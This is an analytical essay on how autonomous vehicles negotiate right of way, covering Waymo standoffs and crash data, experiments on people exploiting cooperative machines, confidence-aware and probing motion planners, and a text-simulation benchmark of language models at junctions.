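Driverless cars have blocked roads often enough to make Ludwick's complaint about passive driving believable, but few of the recorded cases clearly involve a bad forecast of what others would do. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes an account of six Cruise cars that stopped at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that six Waymos blocked the way to a freeway ramp in April 2024, and drivers had to get out and move traffic cones to get past. The same article describes a case that November that looks more like cautious drivers waiting for each other. Two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van, facing a third that had stopped while trying to pass the van from the opposite direction.

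Such scenes continued after Waymo's cars became more assertive. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco after two of them appeared to have touched. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* raises the possibility that the new software was making things worse, but also suggests that the cars may wait for an employee after any contact, in which case they weren't waiting for each other.

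The same doubt applies to a power outage in San Francisco, when Waymos appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. When signals are dead, drivers have to work out who goes next, so a car that underestimates how much others will yield could easily get stuck. But the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, focuses on what a car does while it waits for remote assistance, and wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. A car that has stopped to request help may not be predicting anyone's behaviour. That is even more likely for the two Waymos that reportedly sat through green lights for 50 minutes, described in Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*.

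By contrast, on 6 November 2026, a Waymo edged toward an opening near California Highway Patrol cars while officers were holding back freeway traffic to clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car hesitated, and dropped back when the officers closed the gap. California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways that month, citing this and other incidents, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The car's main failure was not recognising that the police had closed the road, which is a mistake about rules.

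### What the crash figures can show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% below the benchmark. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

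The company has an interest in these results, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the reduction in reportable crashes was only 35%. The researchers had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and they counted only 64 driverless Waymo crashes as reportable.

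Both comparisons bear on whether Waymos crash less than people do. Neither compares the newer, bolder Waymo with the older one, and the IIHS data end before anyone reported the change. Subtracting Waymo's totals for the end of 2025 from those for June 2026 gives a rough picture of the most recent six months. These are the results for San Francisco:

| | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
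|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 53.5 million | 28.9 million |
| Injury-causing crashes | 41 | 14 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 7.47 | about 5.3 |
| Reduction against the benchmark | 90% | 91% |

The 37% fall in Waymo's crash rate is weak evidence for assertive driving, because the human benchmark fell by 29%. Relative to human drivers, Waymo's rate hardly changed. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to the parts of the city where its cars drive, so the benchmark most likely fell because much of the newer driving was on easier streets. The crash counts are also small, and if the true rate had stayed the same, a split this favourable to 2026 would still occur about one time in ten. December is a poor dividing line, because Waymo had been changing the cars' driving style since at least the previous spring.

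If bolder driving were making Waymo's cars less safe, we would expect more injuries in crashes at junctions, in sideswipes and with pedestrians, where two road users most often want the same space. Waymo lists 25 injury crashes of these kinds in the first 171 million miles and 9 in the 101 million added since, though the later figures also include Atlanta for the first time. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out a modest increase in risk hidden by some other improvement, since Waymo was also updating the rest of its software and moving into new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) puts Waymo's expansion at 15 cities, and the safety figures cover only five of them.

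Cautious driving can lead to crashes in which somebody runs into a car that has stopped unexpectedly. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much smaller in front-to-rear crashes than in crashes at junctions. Its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with 169 for the human benchmark, and in 15 at junctions, compared with 404.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those happened at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver should have stopped, and only six happened while the Waymo was yielding to someone. Another 12 vehicles hit a stopped Waymo from other directions, and one of those drivers seems to have hit it on purpose, cutting the Waymo off and then reversing into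 it twice.

The reviewers conclude that when Waymo made mistakes, it was almost always by being too cautious. In Palo Alto, for instance, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was entering against a red light, and the cyclist rode into its side. As with Zoox's swerve in Las Vegas, yielding put the car in the other person's path. However, the review relies on Waymo's own crash reports and covers a period when the driving style was already changing.

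Waymo could isolate the effect by running both versions of the software at the same time, in the same areas, on randomly chosen cars. Even then, injuries are too rare to be a practical measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in the injury-crash rate, Waymo would need about 530 million miles with each version, or more than five years of driving at the pace of early 2026. It could detect changes in hard braking, near misses and time spent blocking traffic much sooner. To learn whether the forecasts had also improved, engineers would need to compare each version's predictions of whether people would yield with what those people did.

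### Do people expect less of machines, or feel freer to exploit them?

Bindley compares the old Waymos to a nice guy "tired of being taken advantage of". Laboratory experiments suggest that people do take advantage of obliging machines, and help explain why. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested two explanations for why people might cooperate less with a machine than with a person. People may expect less cooperation from the machine, or expect just as much but feel freer to exploit it.

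The researchers told each participant whether the partner was a person or an AI agent, asked them to predict the partner's choice, and had them play a single game for up to about two dollars. The AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide whether to split the points, 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever one player does, the other earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In Stag Hunt, a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too.

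| Game (participants) | Expected cooperation from a human / AI | Cooperated with a human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player (403 in both roles) | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (201) | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken (204) | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt (205) | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from machines as from other people (none of the differences was statistically significant), but they took advantage of machines more. They did so only when it earned them more money. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner loses money but leaves the partner even worse off. People did not betray machines significantly more than they betrayed other people in that game, so a wish to beat the machine can't be the main motive.

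Chicken is the game most like two cars meeting at a junction. A player who presses on gets 100 points if the other yields and nothing otherwise. A player who yields gets 70 points if the other also yields and 20 otherwise. If p is the chance that the other yields, pressing on is better when 100p exceeds 70p + 20(1 − p), or when p is above 40%. Partners yielded 69% of the time, so a purely selfish player should have pressed on against both humans and machines. Most people yielded anyway when their partner was human, but fewer did when it was a machine.

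The evidence from Chicken is also the weakest. The gap was only just significant on a one-sided test, and it shrank when the researchers repeated the game with new descriptions of the AI agent, whereas the Trust result remained. In another game, Reciprocity, which tested whether people would repay a partner who had knowingly taken a risk for them, 43% repaid a human and 22% repaid an AI agent. People who exploited the AI agent also reported less guilt than those who exploited a human. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which likewise found that people behave more selfishly toward computer players.

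A machine that learned by watching people play the Trust game with each other would expect 75% of second players to share with it, but only 34% would. Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, warns in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that self-driving cars will cause traffic jams if nobody lets them join the traffic.

The gap varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans who had played the same Trust game and Prisoner's Dilemma earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated at almost identical rates with humans (41%) and AI agents (42%). As second players in the Trust game, 66% shared with a human and 56% with an AI agent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their expectations of the two kinds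 of partner did not differ significantly either.

That does not prove that people in Japan never exploit machines. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. There is stronger evidence, at least for the Trust game, that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Guilt may restrain the Japanese participants, though the study shows only a correlation.

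### "Bullying" on real roads

Drivers say they would treat self-driving cars worse than they treat human drivers. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea and found that they were more inclined to bully automated vehicles than to bully human drivers. TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study* describes a survey by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear in which combative drivers looked forward to self-driving cars because they expected they could push them around. Both surveys record stated intentions, which people can report without having to act on them.

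People may not notice that a car is driving itself. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video of a car braking repeatedly in front of either an AV or a human driver. Viewers judged the behaviour more acceptable toward the AV only when the question drew attention to who the victim was. The researchers suggest that AVs might need to look and behave like ordinary cars, which is hard for a robotaxi covered in sensors.

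Expectations probably matter more on the road than they did in the games, because real AVs have a reputation for stopping, whereas Karpus and colleagues made their AI agents cooperate exactly as often as people. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people in which pedestrians were more willing to cross in front of AVs than in front of human drivers and considered it less risky. They may have been relying on the cars to brake without feeling any freer to be rude.

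Traffic recordings are ambiguous in the same way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 in which the driver cut in ahead of another human. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human, and a similar difference remained when the researchers matched the cases for speed. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of Waymos (9.1% against 14.4%), when determined bullying would have made them more common.

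Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car that will yield, or may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably. They take the larger speed difference in the Waymo cases as a sign of exploitation. But by their definition of speed difference, the typical driver cutting in was going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing, and a shorter gap was less dangerous than it sounds.

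Other researchers doubt that the cars' actual driving explains much. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that people in experiments followed an automated Chevrolet Bolt more closely than they followed human drivers, and the researchers warned that people could exploit such cars by merging abruptly in front of them. Researchers in a later study objected that drivers' reactions depend on how far they trust the technology. Waymo's change of style offers a way to test this. If drivers respond to how the cars behave, they should leave longer gaps ahead of the newer, more assertive Waymos. If they respond to a general belief about self-driving cars, the gaps should change only as that belief does.

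## Planners that become less certain when another driver surprises them

If drivers change how they treat self-driving cars, forecasts based on their past behaviour will become inaccurate, and engineers can't refit a model during an encounter. Some planners therefore estimate how reliable the forecast is as the encounter unfolds. When another road user does something the forecast gave a low probability, the planner spreads its predictions over more possibilities and usually leaves more room.

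Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built a planner of this kind for a small drone flying around a walking person. In their model, the person picks an action u with probability proportional to

exp(b × Q(u)),

where Q(u) is the value of that action for the person's presumed goal. For someone walking to a known spot, Q is highest for a step straight toward it. The number b (unrelated to the step size b in the level-k controllers) sets how closely the person should follow the model. At b = 0 every action is equally likely, and when b is large the best action is almost certain.

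Fisac and colleagues interpret b as a measure of how good the robot's model is, though researchers usually interpret it as how rational the person is. Their reason is that a person who seems to wander may be stepping around spilled coffee that the robot doesn't know about.

### What one surprise does to a forecast

Suppose another driver can yield or go, and the model scores yielding 2 points higher than going. The probability of yielding is 1/(1 + exp(−2b)), which is 0.98 if b is 2 and 0.55 if b is 0.1. If a planner gives these two values weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it forecasts yielding with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.94.

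Now the driver goes. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of going under the corresponding value of b, which was 0.018 for b = 2 and 0.45 for b = 0.1. The products are 0.016 and 0.045. Rescaling them to sum to one gives new weights of 0.26 and 0.74, which lower the predicted probability of yielding to 0.66.

| Driver's moves so far | Forecast of yielding, b fixed at 2 | Forecast of yielding, b estimated |
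|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| One "go" | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Two "go" | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In the junction game with a go threshold of 0.951, the planner with fixed confidence would pull out no matter how often the driver had refused to yield. After a single "go", the planner that estimates b would need to observe seven yields in a row before pulling out.

But its forecast never falls below 0.55, even if the driver goes a hundred times. A low b only makes the planner unsure what the driver will do. The planner needs a second account of what the driver wants before it can expect the driver to go. Fisac and colleagues allow for this by updating b together with the model's other parameters, such as whether a driver is distracted, cautious or aggressive. They also gradually reduce the weight of old observations, since a model that fits badly now may fit well a minute later.

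### Testing the drone

Sixteen people walked through three settings, giving 48 recorded walks. Fisac and colleagues replayed these walks while a simulated drone flew to its own destination. The drone either estimated b or used a fixed value of 0.05 (hardly trusting the model) or 10 (trusting it almost completely). It rejected any path point where it estimated the chance of a collision to be above 1%.

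When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill, the drone that estimated b stayed further from them than either fixed version and arrived sooner. When people finished by walking to a destination the drone didn't know about, the three versions came about equally close to them, but estimating b saved several seconds.

Surprisingly, the drone with hardly any confidence in its model came closer to people than the one that adapted, possibly because a very wide forecast puts little probability on any one place. If a person were equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66-metre-square room, the chance of finding them in a given 30-centimetre square would be 0.67%, which is under the 1% limit, so the drone could fly almost anywhere. Fisac and colleagues enlarge the square to allow for the drone's flying errors. If this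 added more than about 7 centimetres to its width, making it wider than 37 centimetres, the chance would exceed the limit everywhere and the drone could not fly at all.

The 1% limit also applies only to the most dangerous single moment on a path, so the risk over the whole path can be higher. Ten independent moments at 1% each would give a total risk of almost 10%. The true total should be lower, because a person's positions from one moment to the next are closely related. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to catch what the approximation misses.

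### A safety margin that shrinks

The drone's planner starts with some trust in its model and loses it. Sankar and Han (2019), in *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the other end. Their planner first assumes that every driver is aggressive, which in their model means level-0, and reduces its safety margin as evidence of caution arrives. The margin around another car is

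W(t) = W_m ⊕ P(t) × W_d.

W_m is the set of position errors from using a simple model of how cars move, W_d is the set from not knowing what sort of driver is in the car, and P(t) is the current probability that the driver is aggressive. The symbol ⊕ means adding each error in one set to each error in the other. The planner then picks the action whose worst result, across all errors in the combined set, is best.

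Along a single line, the formula is ordinary addition. If the first kind of error is at most 0.5 metres and the second at most 2 metres, the margin is 2.5 metres when P is 1. The planner updates P much as the level-k controller on the Los Angeles streets did, but adds a fixed amount before rescaling. If that amount is 0.25, three cautious moves in a row reduce P to 0.51 and the margin to 1.5 metres. One aggressive move then raises the margin to 1.7 metres.

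Sankar and Han simulated a lane change on a three-lane highway and compared this planner with one that had no margin and one that always kept the full margin.

| Margin | Runs with a collision | Runs with a completed lane change | Distance needed in the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 78% | 60–70 m |
| Shrinks with evidence | 2% | 93% | about 70 m |
| Always full | 1% | 75% | 90–100 m |

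Most of the safety gain comes from having a margin at all. Adapting the margin led to 18 more lane changes and one more collision per hundred runs. Sankar and Han don't give the number of runs, so the difference between collision rates of 1% and 2% may be due to chance. If it is real, the adaptive planner is the better choice only if a crash is less than 18 times as bad as a missed lane change, and few people would accept that on a real highway.

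The simulated drivers were also all cautious, so the planner was always right to relax. The results therefore don't show how often it would relax around a driver who only looked cautious for a second or two. Its margins around two of the cars never shrank, because an aggressive driver in either car's position would have made the same moves as a cautious one.

A deeper difference from the drone's planner is that Sankar and Han's planner only determines which of two driver types fits better. A distracted driver who fits neither will still resemble one more closely, and if that is the cautious type, the planner shrinks its margin around someone whose behavior it has no model for.

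### Guarding against a driver who fits no model

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, estimate both things at once. They work on the safety monitor, software that lets the planner drive until a collision is about to become unavoidable and then takes over. A traditional monitor guards against anything the other driver's car is physically capable of doing. This keeps the car safe, but the monitor constantly interrupts the planner, and in one simulation it made the car abandon a merge.

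Their monitor models the other driver as either a leader, who expects the robot car to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to it. It keeps a joint belief about the driver's role and b, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. It ignores any manoeuvre that this belief makes very improbable, and guards against the full range of steering and acceleration within the remaining manoeuvres. If the driver fits neither role, the belief shifts to low values of b, which make all manoeuvres about equally likely, so the monitor guards against all of them again.

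The override rates below count how often the monitor was in control at a simulated roundabout, over 20 encounters with each kind of driver.

| Simulated driver | Traditional monitor | Monitor that estimates role and b |
|---|---|---|
| Plays leader or follower well | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, ignores the robot car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision in these tests. Tian and colleagues then removed each half of the estimate in turn. A monitor that estimated the driver's role but always treated the model as reliable had collisions in 25% of encounters with the distracted driver. A monitor that estimated b but assumed that people ignore the robot car had no collisions, but its override rate with a cooperative driver was 24.7, slightly worse than the traditional monitor's. Its model didn't predict that the driver would make room, so the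 monitor responded as if the driver's courtesy were a danger. The drone's planner also assumes that people don't react to the robot, which may do little harm around a light drone but would be a serious handicap in a merge.

A traditional safety monitor's guarantee holds whatever the other driver does, provided that the sensors and the model of the cars' motion are accurate. Tian and colleagues' guarantee also requires the driver to stay within the range of behavior that their monitor still guards against, and a driver who cooperates for two seconds and then swerves may leave that range. When they replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, their monitor flagged fewer as unsafe than the traditional one did, but people still drove closer together than their monitor would have allowed.

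### When the surprise comes too late

This kind of planner adjusts only after another driver surprises it, and the surprising move may itself be the dangerous one. If a car must slow by 5 metres per second before another car moves into its lane, three seconds' notice lets it brake gently, at 1.7 metres per second squared. With half a second's notice, it would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. The forecast in the earlier example would still fall correctly from 0.94 to 0.66, but too late for the car to use it.

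One remedy is to look for earlier clues to what other drivers will do. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicted other cars' lane changes 3 to 4 seconds ahead in simulated merges. Cars that used the predictions to brake early or change lanes themselves avoided collisions in the cases examined.

Another approach is to plan for the surprise before it happens. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts planners that react once another driver's intention is clear with planners that prepare while it is still uncertain. Planners that prepare compute a separate plan for each possible intention, and all the plans begin with the same movements. The car follows this shared beginning until a branching time, when the other driver's intention should be clear enough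 to pick a plan. Zoox's swerve in Las Vegas would not have qualified as a shared beginning, because it left the robotaxi no safe way to continue if the other car stopped.

The junction game gives a rough idea of the benefit. Against the driver who yielded with probability 0.90, going at once lost 10 seconds on average and waiting lost 4.8. Suppose instead that the car eases off briefly and then sees what the driver is doing. It loses 0.5 seconds if the driver yields and 3.5 if not, for an average of 0.8. But if the crash penalty is as high as 1,000 seconds, the advantage over waiting disappears when the car misreads just 4% of the drivers who don't yield.

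In a simulation from *CogDrive* (2025), a car approaching an intersection at 3.2 metres a second slowed slightly while it was unclear whether an oncoming car would yield, then accelerated across once the oncoming car seemed more likely to do so.

### How well separate plans work

In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on 100 randomly generated merges among three other simulated cars.

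| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, for the likeliest forecast | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
| One plan, safe under the four likeliest forecasts | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Two branching plans | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

The first planner is overconfident because it treats its best guess as certain. The second plans for every forecast but doesn't account for the information it will soon receive, and at a busy intersection it got stuck at the entrance. Branching removed the collisions without the extra failures. A hundred runs are too few to rule out occasional collisions, and the simulated drivers followed a standard car-following model, so they were probably easier to predict than people.

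Computing a plan for every forecast takes too long. A version with four branches needed 233 milliseconds per decision, but the planner had to make one every 100 milliseconds. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore merge forecasts that leave the car much the same room to drive in, and make the plan for each merged group safe under every forecast in it. This is safer than dropping the unlikely forecasts, because one of those may be the forecast that the other driver will be pushy.

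The probabilities matter less here than in the junction game. They determine how much weight the planner gives each branch when optimizing speed and comfort, but every branch must avoid a collision regardless of its probability. In *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025), for example, an overtaking vehicle favors a path away from the lane the other vehicle is more likely to take, but keeps a fallback in case the prediction is wrong. A forecasting error then causes some delay, provided that the driver's real intention is among those the planner considered.

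Calibration matters again at the branching time, when the car has to commit to one plan. Zheng and colleagues suggest, for example, treating another driver's intention as settled when its probability passes 0.95, and point out that this is only as safe as the probability is reliable. The car may also have to commit before it is sure enough. In one of Bouzidi and colleagues' intersection scenes, the planner needed 1.7 seconds to become sure enough but could keep both plans open for only 0.9 seconds, so it gave up the faster plan for a more conservative one that allowed it to wait. A version of the planner that did not check for this lack of time failed to cross safely.

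Planners can also be overconfident about their own plans. In *SAFER* (2026), a driving system in simulation classified its default plan as dangerous at 315 moments and switched to another. It predicted that the replacements would be safe in 98% of cases, but only 92% of these moments passed without a collision in the next three seconds. If the 98% figure is a probability, collisions were four times as common as predicted. Some overconfidence is likely whenever a planner compares many options and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk, because it will tend to pick plans whose risk it has underestimated.

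### Asking the other driver with a nudge

Branching planners wait for evidence of how assertive another driver is, but sometimes get none, because cautious and aggressive drivers behave alike until someone gets in their way. *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning* (Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that prompts the other driver to react. A merging car speeds up or steers over a little. An aggressive driver may then hold their speed, while a defensive one makes room. The planner scores each possible movement for progress, safety and how much it is expected to reveal about the other driver, and uses a risk limit to rule out dangerous probes.

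Planners can measure what a probe reveals by how much it reduces entropy, which is one bit when two types of driver are equally likely and zero when the type is certain. Suppose a nudge makes 90% of cautious drivers slow down but only 20% of aggressive ones. If the driver slows, the chance that they are cautious rises from 50% to 82%, and if they don't slow, it falls to 11%. On average, 0.6 bits of uncertainty remain. If the car had hung back, both types would have driven on and the uncertainty would have stayed at one bit.

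In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) also limit the risk of each probe. They average the worst 5 of 100 simulated outcomes and require that average to stay below a cap. They ran 500 simulations per planner in each of two settings.

| Planner | Successful merges | Time to merge | Successful crossings | Time to cross |
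|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probing method, no risk limit | 82% | 6.8 s | 78% | 8.0 s |
| No probing, uncertainty treated as fixed | 87% | 4.7 s | 84% | 5.8 s |
| Gadginmath and colleagues | 92% | 5.3 s | 88% | 6.8 s |
| Chakravarty and colleagues | 96% | 2.0 s | 94% | 4.1 s |

The success rates don't separate crashes from manoeuvres that the car failed to finish, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer crashes. Some of the new planner's speed came from driving closer to other vehicles. When merging, it kept an average gap of 7.6 metres, or about 0.9 seconds at its average speed, compared with 9.8 metres and 1.2 seconds for the planner that didn't probe. In dense, fast traffic, the car had little room to probe usefully, and it sometimes misjudged an aggressive driver and crashed.

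A probe also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. At the simulated intersection, two cars arrived together and neither had the right of way. The other driver took the AV's small probes as a commitment to cross first, and yielded. This is partly an advantage, because an AV that always slows never learns how people respond to a car that starts to go. But the planner can't conclude that the driver was already cooperative before the probe, since the same driver might have gone first if the AV had not probed.

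Chakravarty and colleagues intend probing to influence other drivers as well as gather information about them, and their simulated drivers respond predictably, but real drivers may not. Someone who has learned that the risk cap always makes the car back down has little reason to give way to a nudge, and a nervous driver may brake hard enough to surprise the car behind. An AV can also use probing to make room for another driver. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the source of the earlier probing method, describes a car that first tests how much space a human driver likes to keep at about 20 metres a second. When their lane is about to end, the car moves over and slows down to open a gap of that size for the human to merge into.

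## Language models negotiating right of way in a text simulation

The planners in the last section use driver types that engineers listed in advance. A general-purpose language model has no such list, but its training text describes a great deal of human behaviour, including in traffic. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether six such models can tell from another road user's movements what that person is about to do, and then act in time.

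Every half second of simulated time, the model receives a written description of positions, speeds and recent movements. It replies with a manoeuvre, such as proceeding, yielding or stopping, and a rate of acceleration. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks the other road user's intention, which the description never includes.

The simulation has three scenes. In the standoff, the model's car and another car reach a T-junction. The scene is a game of Chicken in which the other driver has already decided whether to drive through or brake. A driver who means to yield brakes only once the model's car comes close, so hanging back may never reveal the driver's choice. In the pedestrian scene, someone either crosses or lurches toward the road and stops short. In the merge, the model's car joins a road next to a car that may or may not make room, and the model controls only its own car's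 speed.

### Why no fixed policy wins

The two possible intentions in each scene call for opposite actions, so a car that always acts the same way must fail against one of them. Kumar checked this by running simple policies for 200 episodes per scene. The "expert" is a short set of rules, such as creeping up to the junction and watching what the other car does.

| Policy | Standoff: success / collision | Pedestrian: success / collision | Merge: success / collision |
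|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 89% / 11% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Always proceed | 50% / 50% | 61% / 39% | 64% / 36% |
| Always stop | 0% / 52% | 0% / 19% | 0% / 64% |

Always stopping ends in a collision in 52% of standoffs, slightly more often than always proceeding does, although Kumar describes it as leading to deadlock. Presumably the car stops with its front end in the other car's path. On a real road, a car that stopped short of the junction would seldom be hit. A collision in this test is therefore poor evidence that a model was too assertive.

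### What the six models did

Each model also played 200 episodes per scene.

| Model | Standoff success | Pedestrian success | Merge success | Correct decisions in standoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83% | 71% | 50% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 49% | 56% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 44% | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 17% | 52% | 99% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58% | 58% | 50% | 92% |
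| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 62% | 39% | 41% |

All six models did worse at the merge than a car that always proceeds, although Gemini's shortfall could be due to chance. Kumar's "cautious" policy succeeds in 36% of merges, so choosing between it and always proceeding by coin toss at the start of each episode would succeed half the time, exactly as often as three of the models did. When another car won't make room, the expert slows down and merges behind it, which the models rarely managed. Averaged over the three scenes, always proceeding succeeds 58% of the time, and only Qwen, Gemini and Llama 3.3 did better.

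The last column compares the model's manoeuvres with the other driver's hidden intention. Mistral chose correctly in 92% of standoffs but got through only 58%, so in at least a third of them it made the right choice and still failed. Kumar concludes that recognising an intention and acting on it at the right moment are separate skills. That may be true, but the gap in standoffs comes almost entirely from Mistral. The two figures are within a point of each other for four of the other models. The simulator also replaces badly formatted replies with a conservative default, so a model that makes formatting errors will look hesitant.

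DeepSeek's trouble with pedestrians was mostly stalling, and it ran out of time in 65% of those episodes. In one logged run, it braked for a feint and then kept nudging forward without clearing the crossing. Kumar credits it with correct decisions in 47% of pedestrian episodes, but this is weak evidence that it often read the pedestrian properly. About 39% of the pedestrians cross, judging by how often a car that always proceeds hits one, so a model that braked for everybody would score about 39% if braking for those who cross counts as correct.

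These results call for some caution because Kumar is the sole author and the models were older or smaller than the best available in June 2026. The paper also has two inconsistencies, though the broad pattern doesn't depend on them. The expert scores 89% in standoffs in the comparison of simple policies but 100% in the table of language models, so DeepSeek's 98% could be above or just below the expert's score. Kumar writes that all six models scored between 50% and 56% on the merge, but the smallest scored 39%.

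A model given a written scene also doesn't have to interpret images or video. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models that take in images as well as text were worse than a purpose-built system at predicting from first-person video whether a pedestrian would cross. They overtook it only after extra training on the task.

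### When the other driver bluffs

Kumar first tried to make the standoff harder by adding random errors to the description of the other car. This made no difference, apparently because the models could average the errors out over several turns. Two other changes worked better. In the second tier, both kinds of driver behave identically until the model's car is close. In the third, the other driver begins by faking its intentions. A driver who means to go first brakes gently, then stops yielding as soon as the model responds to the braking.

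In the bluffing tier, Qwen fell from 90% to 40% and DeepSeek from 90% to 60%, while Gemini stayed near 100%. The starting figures don't match the main table. Every score is also close to a multiple of ten, so each may have come from only a few episodes. With ten episodes, a fall from nine successes to six could easily be due to chance.

Kumar takes Gemini's result as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and intend. But a simpler rule, waiting until the other car has either stopped or gone past, would produce the same result. Qwen and DeepSeek reasonably took braking as a sign of yielding, since most drivers who slow down at a junction intend to yield. Their mistake was to treat one early cue as conclusive, much as Zoox's software did with the car edging out of a driveway.

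### Do models have a temperament?

The models that did best in standoffs tended to do badly with pedestrians, and Kumar concludes that "they are carrying a temperament", with some too polite and others too assertive. The evidence for this is thin, since the correlation between the two scores is −0.57 across only six models. If the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would still appear nearly a quarter of the time.

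DeepSeek's success rate is stronger evidence against the claim. About half the drivers in the standoffs yield. A model that was timid with everyone would stall against those drivers, and one that was pushy with everyone would hit the rest. DeepSeek got through 98% of the time, so it must have gone when the other driver yielded and waited when they didn't.

If models had fixed temperaments, instructions should also make little difference. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, tested this with five newer models. They first recorded 3,456 encounters in which two people, one playing a pedestrian and the other a driver, used keyboards to control their speeds. Each began with 50 points and paid for changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50, while a collision left the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.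 If we ignore the cost of changing speed, a driver who goes first ends with 100 points, and one who yields keeps 50. Going is then worthwhile if

100p − 100(1 − p) > 50,

or when p, the chance that the pedestrian yields, is above 75%. For the pedestrian the go threshold is 80%.

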